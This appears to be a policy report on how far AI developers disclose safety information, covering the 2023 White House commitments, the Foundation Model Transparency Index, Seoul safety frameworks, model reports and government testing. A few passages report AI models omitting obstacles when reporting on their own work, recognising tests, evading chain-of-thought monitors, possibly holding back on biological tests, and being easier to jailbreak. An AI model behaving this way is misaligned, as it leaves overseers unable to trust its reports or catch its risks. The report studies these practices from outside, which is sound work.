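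Default passes also explain why the highest average score, 92%, was for watermarking and related methods of tracing AI-generated content. Half the companies had no flagship model that produced sound or images, so the researchers gave them full marks on all four relevant indicators. Without those 32 automatic passes, the overall average falls from 53% to 50%.

All 16 companies got credit for joining an information-sharing forum, because all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, the government testing centre that later became CAISI. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that companies gave the government non-public information through this consortium. Only 56% of companies got credit for sharing information with other companies, and 44% for belonging to a forum that shared information about risks. Most of these points came from membership of industry bodies, which gave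 companies a way to share information but is not evidence of what they shared.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic, or 12.5% of the signatories, got credit for sharing information with governments. Both had signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to new models before and after release. To get credit, a company needed a lasting arrangement, begun on its own initiative, for sharing non-public safety information. Cohere and Stability AI had taken part in a Senate forum on AI, but at the Senate's invitation and without any continuing arrangement. Microsoft and Meta supplied services to federal agencies, but had not disclosed what they told those agencies about their models. Google mentioned conferences and meetings, but did not make clear whether officials learned anything non-public there.

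| What the researchers looked for | Companies credited (of 16) | Did the commitments require publication? |
|---|---|---|
| Report on the model's capabilities | 16 | Yes |
| Membership of a forum on safety standards | 16 | No |
| Report on inappropriate uses | 15 | Yes |
| Sharing safety information with other companies | 9 | No |
| Membership of a forum that shares information on risks | 7 | No |
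| Report on societal risks | 7 | Yes |
| Report on evaluations of severe risks | 5 | Yes, where responsible |
| Report on results of adversarial testing | 5 | Yes |
| Sharing safety information with governments | 2 | No |

### Broken promises and unpublished evidence

A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence that the company kept its promise. The company may have broken the promise, or kept it without publishing evidence. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and note that only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything. The commitment on red-teaming also mentions publication, but only as part of the same reports. They still thought it fair to judge companies on public evidence, because the companies had made their promises publicly and spoken in favour of transparency.

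How much researchers can learn from a zero depends on how likely a company that keeps its promise is to publish evidence of it. Suppose half of all companies keep a certain promise, and the rest never publish anything suggesting that they do. If 90% of the companies that keep it publish evidence, a company with no public evidence has only a 9% chance of having kept it. If 20% publish, the chance is 44%, so researchers learn very little from finding no evidence.

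A company that wants outsiders to look for flaws normally has to tell them about any reward for reporting them, so silence suggests that it offers none. Eight companies scored zero on this commitment, and it is reasonable to suspect that most of them had no reward programme, though Cohere had an invitation-only one and lost the point for revealing too little about it. Silence about the security of model weights is harder to interpret, because a company might have excellent protection but withhold the details to avoid helping thieves. The average score of 17% for security is therefore poor evidence that weights were badly protected, although it confirms that outsiders could not tell. At least one company met each of the three security indicators, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that others could publish more without weakening their security.

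The results on public reporting are the best evidence of broken promises, because here a company that published nothing had broken its promise. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Only five published evaluations of severe risks, and only five published the results of adversarial testing. This roughly fits the theory of voluntary disclosure, which predicts that companies will readily publish facts that help sell a product and be slower to publish the rest. Some of the zero scores are debatable. IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia published safety evaluations but scored zero because they reported no results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. The commitments allowed companies to withhold such results when publishing them would be irresponsible.

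High scores are open to doubt too. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI earned the point for external red-teaming by taking part in the same public challenge. In 2024 Stein-Perlman criticised OpenAI for excluding problems with its models from its reward programme, but Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for that commitment, citing a 2023 OpenAI document as evidence that the programme covered such problems. They also gave it full marks for red-teaming, based on the report for its o1 model. Their rules excluded leaks and press coverage, such as an OpenAI whistleblower's account in the Washington Post, which Transformer cites. The whistleblower said the company rushed its internal tests of another model, GPT-4o, into a single week and "basically failed at the process".

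The study also cannot show whether the promises changed anything. It scored only companies that had signed, and did not measure what they were doing beforehand. Its automated search covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, so a company could get credit for something it did months before signing. The July signatories scored higher than the later ones, although both groups had had more than 15 months to act. Wang and colleagues think the difference is more likely to reflect how well the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments than the extra time they had.

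### Why the White House could not tell either

The White House created no way to monitor the promises. It set no deadlines, asked for no progress reports and did not define what would count as keeping a commitment. Much of the promised work, such as red-teaming and limiting access to model weights, happens inside the companies, so officials could learn about it only from what the companies published or chose to tell them.

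The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024), which announced that Apple had signed the commitments, illustrates the difference a reporting duty makes. It reported that federal agencies had completed every task due within 270 days under President Biden's executive order on AI. It called the companies' commitments "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation" but did not say whether the first 15 companies had kept them.

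Under the promise to share information with governments, officials would know what a company had told them but not what it had left out. As in Dye's model, a company could withhold bad news and look like one with nothing to report. A requirement to answer fixed questions at fixed times would have made this harder.

Without such a requirement, companies assessed themselves. Meta claimed to have met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models that anyone could already read. Salesforce took credit for a reward programme without specifying that it covered the company's AI systems. Wang and colleagues rejected both claims, but praised Anthropic for a web page listing what it had done on each of its commitments. In March 2025 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found that Anthropic had removed the 2023 commitments from its website, according to People of Color in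 Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that the company still intended to honour them. Anthropic still publishes an account, last updated in July 2026, of how it is "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments. Outsiders can check the specific claims on such a page, but the company chooses what goes on it and can take it down.

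Wang and colleagues make three recommendations for future commitments:

- **Precision.** Each commitment should state a specific goal and what evidence would show that a company had met it.
- **Targeting.** Commitments should fit a company's role. It made little sense to ask companies that mostly did not develop models to strengthen security around model weights. A separate set of White House commitments in 2024, on sexual imagery made without consent, gave Meta and Microsoft different duties to match the different services they ran.
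- **Public verification.** Companies should have to account for what they have done, for example in a report six months after signing, which should also help to show what they would have done anyway.

Companies may be less willing to sign precise commitments, since vague ones require less of them. The White House could have asked for security details in confidence and left everything else to the public report. It would still have needed someone to check what the companies wrote. Its accord of September 2026 gives that job to outside auditors.

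## The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index publicly ranks AI companies by how much they disclose about their foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many uses. Researchers from Stanford and other American universities have published three editions, the first in October 2023 and the latest in December 2025, each scoring companies out of 100. The researchers have no official authority, but unlike the White House in 2023, they put 100 detailed questions to companies and publish the answers.

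The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), aimed to encourage developers to share more about how they build and deploy models. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.7 in 2025, though both changes are smaller than they look.

### How the scoring works

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, scores companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power; 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and safeguards; and 36 cover how people use it and how the company monitors that use. A company gets either one point or none for each indicator.

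In spring 2025 the researchers invited 23 companies to submit reports answering every question, and seven agreed. The researchers compiled reports for six others, including Anthropic and xAI, that they considered too important to leave out. They used public documents, which an AI agent helped them find. Two people scored each answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. Every company then saw its provisional score and could contest it or disclose more. This stage raised the average score by nearly 10 points and the score of AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, by 19.

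The first indicator covers the methods a company used to acquire its training data. The scoring notes list six: existing public datasets, crawling the web, data from the company's own products, licensed data, data that people create or label, and data that other models generate. To get the point, a company has to make clear which of these and any other methods it used. According to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI answered that it had trained its o3 model on "diverse datasets, including" public information from the internet, information from partners, and information from users, trainers and researchers. It got no point because the scorers could not tell exactly which methods it had used. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives Anthropic the point for a similar but more specific passage about Claude 4. Anthropic listed paid contractors, users who had opted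 in and data it had generated itself, and said it ran its own web crawler.

Neither company had to name a data source to get this point, and the scorers could not check either answer against the company's files. On some questions, a company can also get a point by explaining that it lacks the information, for example because its cloud provider has not told it how much energy a training run used. In Dye's model, companies hide bad results by staying silent. Giving points for admitting ignorance should make this harder, though the researchers have to take the admission on trust.

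### New disclosures in 2024

For the first edition, the researchers scored ten companies on information that was already public. For the second, they asked 19 companies to submit reports, and 14 did. These companies each disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, according to Wan and colleagues. For AI21 Labs, Writer and Aleph Alpha, new information accounted for about half of their points.

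The best evidence that the index draws out information is that companies disclosed facts in reports they wrote for it. Some answers were easy to give, such as the statements by several companies that they used no human labour to create training data. More substantially, several companies revealed for the first time how much compute they had used to train their flagship models, a figure that regulators may need to decide whether a law applies.

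It is harder to tell whether companies responded to the ranking or simply to being asked. The researchers ranked companies in both years but asked them for reports only in the second, and no comparison group received the questions without being ranked. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) credits the index, "in tandem with other interventions", with the improvement.

The index's 2025 findings on the theft of model weights bear more directly on severe risks. Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments had found that most signatories published nothing about how they protected their weights. In the 2025 index, 8 of the 13 companies described measures against theft, and Wan and colleagues attribute the difference to new disclosures that the index prompted. The two studies covered different companies and used different tests, so the improvement may be smaller than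 it appears. Still, Anthropic and Google both answered the question about theft, although they cited security as a reason for not answering others.

### How much of the 2025 fall is real

Most of the 17-point fall in the average came from a change in which companies the researchers scored. Five companies that had averaged over 60 in the 2024 edition were missing in 2025. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell by only about 6 points, from about 55 to 49.

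Even those 6 points may not reflect greater secrecy, because the questions changed too. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same. The researchers adapted 36 from earlier ones and added 55 new ones. They deliberately made several harder. A company could once get a point for describing its model's capabilities as broadly as "text generation", but it now has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. Two of the nine companies, Anthropic and Mistral, also stopped submitting their own reports. This probably lowered their scores, since only the company can answer some of the questions. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, while those whose reports the researchers compiled averaged 25.

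Mistral had the largest fall, 37 points to 18, partly because the researchers assessed a model with freely downloadable weights in 2024 and a closed one in 2025. Meta fell by 29 points to 31, and OpenAI by 14 to 35, although both submitted reports in both years. Harder questions cannot fully explain these falls, because Writer gained 16 points and IBM gained 31. IBM reached 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. The Stanford centre that houses the index has partnerships with Google and IBM, which Wan and colleagues say did not affect the scoring.

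Companies also became less willing to take part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of those contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. Companies that declined received no score unless the researchers decided to assess them anyway, so a company that expected to do badly had a fair chance of staying out of the ranking by declining.

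### Disclosures that companies withdrew

The clearest evidence of growing secrecy is that some companies declined to answer questions in 2025 that they had answered in 2024. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024, but named no provider for o3 in 2025. AI21 Labs had reported training on 1.2 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process), along with its compute, energy use and carbon emissions. It disclosed none of these for its next flagship model, even though the company had the third-highest score in the index.

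OpenAI also became vaguer about how it deals with misuse. Its report on GPT-4 described a system of human reviewers and automated classifiers, with warnings, suspensions and bans for repeat offenders. The o3 report said only that the model could refuse to use its image generator if a request might break the rules. Meta had published the categories of harmful behaviour it considered for Llama 2, but it published neither such a list nor a technical report for Llama 4.

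Some of the changes are less clear-cut. Meta stopped disclosing how many chips it had used for training, which Wan and colleagues count as a partial regression. But Meta did disclose the type of chip and the total chip-hours, which are a better guide to how much compute the training took.

These companies declined to disclose facts about new models that they had disclosed about old ones, so what the public knows goes out of date. They did not retract the earlier disclosures, which can still help a regulator interpret a refusal. For example, OpenAI certainly knows who provides its computing power, so a lack of information cannot explain its silence.

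### Why large developers stay in the middle

Wan and colleagues suggest that major companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little to gain from a high one. They scored five of the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and all five finished between fourth and ninth out of 13.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
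| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |

The gap between the highest and lowest scores among these companies shrank from 42 points in 2023 to 15 in 2025. Amazon moved up from the bottom, while Meta and OpenAI fell from near the top.

The explanation does not fit xAI, a frontier developer that came joint last. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (Stanford HAI, 2025), by four of the researchers, puts more weight on how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency than on industry-wide incentives. The wide range of scores supports this view, but a company's priorities may depend on its customers. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, and the seven that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask about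 training data and safeguards. Amazon is an exception among the companies that sell to businesses, and four companies are too few to settle the matter.

IBM may also have less to lose by disclosing. It put the total cost of one of its Granite models at $10 million. Leading models cost many times more, and their methods are worth more to competitors. Google told the researchers that compute figures, combined with other details, could help competitors work out its approach. Developers disclose the least about compute for the models that probably used the most.

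The theory of unravelling, in which silence counts as bad news, assumes that the audience knows which answers are good. A buyer knows that a high safety score is better than a low one, but not whether a larger training dataset is better, and so has no reason to assume the worst when a company withholds the dataset's size. This helps explain why so many companies can leave questions unanswered. Dye's explanation, that a company may not have the information, does not work here because every developer must have a good idea of how much data it used. Verrecchia's model, in which disclosure itself harms the company, fits better. If a company suffers only when it ranks near the bottom, it will answer the least harmful questions until it is safely above that group, and then stop.

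As with the White House commitments, companies were more willing to report on capabilities than on risks. Twelve of the 13 companies published results on what their models could do, but only four published results on risks when they released the model. Wan and colleagues note that risk results could expose a company to lawsuits.

### What a regulator could use

Only about a fifth of the indicators directly concern severe risks. Many of the others, such as those on data retention and notice of model changes, help customers. Researchers benefit most from the indicators on access to data and code, and others cover the environment and data workers' pay.

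| What the company disclosed | Companies credited (of 13) | Most useful to |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of use | 13 | Buyers |
| Results of capability tests | 12 | Buyers |
| Risks it considered | 9 | Regulators |
| Measures against theft of weights | 8 | Regulators |
| Thresholds for unacceptable risk | 7 | Regulators |
| Outside parties hired to assess risks | 5 | Regulators |
| Results of risk tests at release | 4 | Regulators |
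| How well its safeguards work | 3 | Regulators |
| Compute used in the final training run | 2 | Regulators |
| Code and prompts for repeating risk tests | 1 | Researchers |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 | Researchers |

A company's total score is a poor guide to whether it has disclosed what a regulator needs to know. A company gets as much credit for disclosing its water use as for describing how it protects its model weights. A regulator may learn little even from a point for risk testing. IBM got one by reporting its model's scores on explicit content, deception, discrimination, harmful information, violence, substance abuse and leaks of personal data. Those results do not show whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon. The researchers also assess one released flagship model per company, so a developer can score well without mentioning a more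 powerful model it uses internally.

EleutherAI, a research group that releases open models, argued that the first edition mainly measured how well companies documented commercial products. It warned that a large company could hire people to write documents that met the criteria without changing its practices. It also calculated that releasing a model's weights and training data, which lets outsiders check a developer's claims, earned only 3 of 100 points. The critics had ties to BLOOM-Z, a research model they thought had been scored unfairly low, but their argument about documentation does not depend on that model. The 2025 edition partly addresses that argument by giving a company credit for a reproducible test only if it publishes the code and prompts.

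Another ranking, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, focuses more on severe risks. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). They judged the quality of the companies' safety work as well as how much the companies disclosed, but they too relied on public documents and the companies' survey answers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller safety frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. That timing makes it hard to credit a ranking with much of the change.

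Neither ranking can capture everything that companies tell governments in confidence. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), a review of 13 organisations, describes a shift towards sharing information privately, encouraged by both voluntary commitments and recent laws. A company's public score could therefore fall even though it is telling its regulator more.

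Training data has been among the most opaque subjects in all three editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Wan and colleagues expect that to start changing with the 2026 edition, because European law requires public summaries of training data.

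## Safety frameworks and model reports since the 2024 Seoul summit

The Foundation Model Transparency Index asks every company the same questions. A regulator can learn more about severe risks from safety frameworks (companies' policies on dangerous capabilities) and model reports, but each company largely chooses the questions these documents cover. At a May 2024 AI summit in Seoul, co-hosted by Britain and South Korea, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks.

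### The Seoul commitments

Nine of the sixteen (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had already signed the White House commitments. The others were xAI and six organisations from outside the United States: Mistral of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu of China, now called Z.ai. More companies joined later.

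Under the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company had to publish its framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Each company had to name the thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without safeguards, explain how it chose them, monitor how close its models came to crossing them, and describe what it would do if a model crossed one. "In the extreme", companies would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

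These promises are more useful to a regulator than the White House ones because a company commits to a test before it knows the result. In Dye's model of disclosure, a company can hide a bad result because outsiders cannot tell whether it has one. A company with a published threshold is supposed to know whether its model has crossed it, so a regulator has good reason to treat a refusal to answer as bad news.

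The companies also promised to be open about how they carried out the commitments. They could withhold anything that would add to the risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, if the harm from publishing it outweighed the benefit to society. Each company judges this for itself, and outsiders cannot check its judgment without seeing the information. Even then, companies "should still share" the details with trusted actors, including their home governments, "as appropriate". A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, so American officials have some claim to results that OpenAI withholds from the public. British or Brazilian officials have one only if OpenAI counts them among its other trusted actors.

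Companies may also change their approach as the science develops, as long as they publish their reasons. A company whose model is about to cross a threshold could therefore raise the threshold, explain why, and claim it had kept its promise to be transparent.

METR, an American nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, counted 12 companies with published safety frameworks by the end of 2025, when 20 had signed the Seoul commitments. Google published the second version of its framework on February 4, 2025, six days before the French summit opened. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that Z.ai still had no published framework, and it told Mistral to publish a full one.

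A missing framework is one of the few breaches that anyone can confirm, though it does not prove that the company has done no testing. Some signatories may have had little to test, because the commitments define frontier models as those that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and several signatories were well behind. But the commitment to publish a framework by the summit applied to all of them.

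### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

The companies also reaffirmed in Seoul that they would publicly report their models' capabilities, limitations, and suitable and unsuitable uses. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without a model report, so people began using it with no safety results to consult. Two weeks later Fortune (2025) described the omission as an apparent violation of Google's promises to the US government and in Seoul.

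A spokesperson for Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini, replied that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The spokesperson had first told Fortune this on April 2, a week before the article appeared. Google later published a model card in which it called the March version "Experimental", so the card was not late if experimental versions do not count as releases.

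Google's reply did not answer its critics, because it described what the company had tested and they were asking what it had published. Google could still argue that it kept its word, since the Seoul commitments set no deadline for model reports. But a late report is less useful to a regulator, who can no longer use it to spot a problem before the public starts using the model. Google published a separate report on how the later Gemini 3 Pro measured up to the company's safety framework. In it, Google DeepMind conceded that its estimates of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse were "highly uncertain" because they rested on so little historical evidence.

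### What OpenAI reported about GPT-6.2

OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17, the day it released GPT-6.2 Astra and its cheaper companion, Sol. The report rates both models on three dangers that OpenAI tracks under its safety framework, which has two levels of concern, High and Critical. According to the verdicts quoted in Mowshowitz's commentary on the report, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), both models reached Critical for hacking and High for biological and chemical weapons, but only Astra reached High for AI self-improvement.

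These levels have definite meanings. In September, GPT-6 Astra became OpenAI's first model to reach Critical for hacking. OpenAI's *Safety overview* explained that, with the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI also reported unfavourable results for the new models. Compared with GPT-6 Astra, they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their own work. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). OpenAI found that the models had become easier to jailbreak, and it adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse.

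The theory of voluntary disclosure predicts that companies will be slow to publish results like these. But OpenAI was not entirely free to stay silent, because California has required a transparency report with each new frontier model since January 2026. Outside testers had also examined the model and could publish their own findings. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes such reports harshly, gave OpenAI credit for admitting that Astra had reached High for self-improvement "rather than dodging".

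Readers have to take more on trust about safeguards. OpenAI wrote that it had applied its "strongest safeguards yet" and had strengthened its internal safety and security. The first claim compares the safeguards only with OpenAI's earlier ones, so it could be true even if they are still too weak.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) devotes less than a page to internal deployment and about 28 pages to how well people can monitor the model, judging by its contents list. Mowshowitz summarises the internal deployment section in two sentences, reporting that OpenAI had been using the models itself, with controls similar to those it applies to customers. The card does draw on OpenAI's internal experience elsewhere, in five pages that use records from the company's own coding agents to forecast misbehaviour.

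The most important omission concerns OpenAI's unreleased models. The November section on internal deployment is about Astra and Sol, the two models the company was putting on sale. OpenAI described Astra as the first model at the High level for self-improvement that it was "deploying externally", so an unreleased model may have reached that level earlier. A regulator would want to know whether one did, when, and what OpenAI had been using it for.

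An outside tester found a problem that tests of the finished product would have missed. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) states that OpenAI gave the organisation access 22 days before the release, on October 26. SecureBio tested several versions of Astra, some with safeguards switched off. With the separate biological filters disabled, an early version rarely refused requests in a test about evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. Versions with the full set of safeguards had refused all along, so customers would probably not have noticed that one layer of protection had failed.

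SecureBio found no large jump in Astra's biological capabilities, which fits OpenAI's account. Mowshowitz worries that the biological test scores in OpenAI's report may be unreliable, because the model may have recognised the tests and held back.

Model reports also go out of date quickly. The model described in OpenAI's September report was the company's flagship for 75 days, until GPT-6.2 replaced it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 was current for 69 days, until the company released version 5.2 of each on November 9. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. The public gets Fable, which has stronger safeguards, and approved organisations can apply for Mythos. A regulator reading a test result therefore has to check which of the two it describes.

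### Promises to notify governments

Governments that learn about a dangerous capability from a model report usually do so on the day of release. Some companies have promised to tell officials directly, but early versions of these promises had different triggers. Anthropic's October 2024 policy committed it to notifying a US government body if a model needed stronger protections than those of its second safety level. Google DeepMind (2025) said in its February framework that it would "aim to share information" with the authorities if a model reached a critical capability level and posed an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety.

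Suppose a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, but its developer believes that its filters block all such requests. Anthropic's wording would require the developer to notify the government because the capability alone calls for stronger protection, while Google's would let it stay silent because it considers the risk mitigated. If the developer stayed silent, the government would have no chance to check whether the filters work, which is what the developer is most likely to be wrong about.

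Both companies have since revised their policies. The 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* includes levels for a model's ability to do AI research and for its stealth and awareness of its own situation. The Future of Life Institute credits Google with extending the framework to manipulation, misalignment and internal deployment. Google has therefore committed to looking for more kinds of danger, so it could tell a government more.

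OpenAI was behind on this point in July 2026, when the institute's reviewers recommended that it commit to notifying authorities whenever a model crossed a risk threshold. California requires incident reports and quarterly summaries, but officials do not learn from these immediately when a model has crossed a threshold.

### Grades for company practice in 2026

The Future of Life Institute's index is the broadest recent independent grading of these practices. Its staff gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026, and five of the nine companies answered its survey. Each of the seven reviewers graded the companies from A to F in six areas, choosing their own weights. The institute then averaged the results on a scale where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0.

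| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

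The top three companies scored higher on information sharing than they did overall. They scored lowest on existential safety, which covers their plans for controlling far more capable AI, and none of them got above a D+.

The grades reflect judgement as well as evidence. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers cannot tell where the reviewers disagreed. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing are whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence. A regulator would learn little about a model from either. Z.ai has no published framework but scored only slightly lower for frameworks than xAI, which has one. The institute attributes Z.ai's rating largely to the rules it faces in China.

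The reviewers' comments are more useful than the letter grades. They found that OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and that xAI had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a deployment decision. They also found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without senior executives' approval. A regulator could read all three frameworks and still not know whether a dangerous test result would delay a model's release.

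Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if their models approached a red line. Some of the revised promises depend on what competitors do, although the Seoul commitment to halt development in the extreme case has no exception for a company whose competitors continue. Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), interpreted the findings as a sign that the companies' voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a lasting replacement.

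### What companies could share before training

A regulator who first hears of a model at its release has missed most of the decisions that shaped it. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, started from the Seoul promise to assess risks "before and during training" where appropriate, and listed what companies could disclose before a large training run begins:

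- when training will start and end
- how much compute it will use
- what the training data contains, such as biological sequences
- what the model should be able to do, and whether it will approach a risk threshold
- how the company will watch for unexpected abilities during training
- where the computing clusters are, who owns them and what powers them
- how the company will protect the run from theft and sabotage
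- who will test the model, with what resources and for how long

A regulator may not know that a model exists. Having companies announce their training runs would address this, since officials would know roughly when to expect results and could ask for them. They could also compare the promised testing time with the time testers actually got.

Officials can check several of the items against one another. For example, 100,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second would complete about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. If a company with that cluster and schedule forecast only 5 × 10²⁵, officials would have reason to ask what it planned to do with the other five-sixths of its capacity. Belfield would extend the comparison to capabilities, since researchers have found fairly regular relationships between a model's compute, its data and its performance. But training can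 produce surprises, so a wrong forecast would not prove that the company had been dishonest.

Belfield expects the burden to be small, because companies plan such expensive runs carefully and already have all the information. A more serious objection is that competitors could use it. Dates and compute could reveal when a product will launch and what it cost, and a competitor might rush to release first. Security details could also help an attacker. Belfield proposes publishing some items and giving others only to governments. For instance, a company might say publicly that its security meets its commitments, but tell only officials which level of a recognised security scale it has reached.

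### What companies disclose about internal models

Even a good report on a training run would not show a regulator how the company uses the finished model internally. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose a list of questions about internal models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. The questions also cover publicly available models that the company uses for sensitive work such as AI research or generating training data. If they excluded these models, a company could stop reporting on its internal use of a model as soon as it released it publicly.

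They would give priority to four questions:

1. Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and how will it respond to them?
2. How do its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public ones?
3. What safeguards apply to the internal models?
4. What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

Charnock and colleagues chose these partly because they would place little burden on companies. They left two of their more revealing questions off the shorter list: what share of the company's internal computing goes to internal models, and how long the models work without human direction. The answers would help a regulator judge how far a company has automated its own research, but they could also prompt competitors to speed up.

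Companies already disclose some of this voluntarily. Anthropic has reported that its staff used Claude Mythos Preview widely late in its development and estimated an average fourfold gain in productivity from it. Anthropic also set aside 24 hours to test the model's alignment before most staff could use it. OpenAI has reported that its researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training of new versions of Codex, and has described how it monitors such agents for misbehaviour. These facts are useful, but each company decides which ones to release and when, so a regulator cannot use them to compare companies or to follow one over time.

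Charnock and colleagues therefore want companies to report every 90 days, or sooner if their internal use changes significantly. Companies would publish a summary and give the details to regulators and trusted outside assessors. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that pressure to publish could discourage companies from examining their own practices closely, just as a duty to disclose test results can discourage testing.

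They also concede that outsiders would struggle to verify the reports, but argue that companies have little incentive to mislead because a false statement would remain on record if the truth came out later. That deterrent is weak for internal models, because so little information about them comes out. A better safeguard is to let outsiders inspect the systems, and companies have started to allow this. In 2026 METR assessed the risks of internal deployment at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all let it examine their strongest internal models. Earlier, METR's David Rein spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Even an honest report on that system would have omitted them, because Anthropic did not know about them.

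## Testing by agreement at the British and American AI institutes

A government that wants to learn about weaknesses a developer has not found, such as those METR uncovered at Anthropic, has to test for itself or rely on someone who does. Two public bodies test the most capable models: Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI, a centre in the US Commerce Department. CAISI was the US AI Safety Institute until 2025 and became CAISSI in autumn 2026. Neither body can order a company to hand over a model.

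When an institute runs a test itself, the company cannot report only its best results. But the company still decides whether the institute gets access, to which version of the model, and for how long.

### From a pledge to signed agreements

In June 2023, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic promised the British government early access to their models. Mulani and Whittlestone, in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, pointed out the same week that nobody had yet put the pledge into practice.

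Mulani and Whittlestone also doubted that access would be enough. A company may run tests that officials lack the skill to repeat. Officials cannot learn some facts, such as how much compute went into a model, by using it. And if they test only finished models, they learn about each one after its training is over. Mulani and Whittlestone proposed a voluntary pilot in which companies would also report to the government on each major training run, ideally at least a month before training began and again at least a month before release. The reports would list every evaluation the company had run, with the results, and describe the compute, the chips and their location. A policy manager and two technical experts could run the scheme. Because companies might test less if the results went to officials, Mulani and Whittlestone suggested that the government give assurances about how it would use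 the information, perhaps including protection from liability.

Britain focused on testing. The institute it founded in November 2023 has about 100 staff and £360 million of government money, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). But its researchers do not receive information about how companies train their leading models, which the reports would have included.

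In February 2024, eight months after the pledge, the institute announced that it had begun testing models before release. The first publication on the AI Security Institute's list to name a model it had tested before release dates from November 2024 and covers Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Until then, outsiders could learn little from the institute about which companies had kept the pledge.

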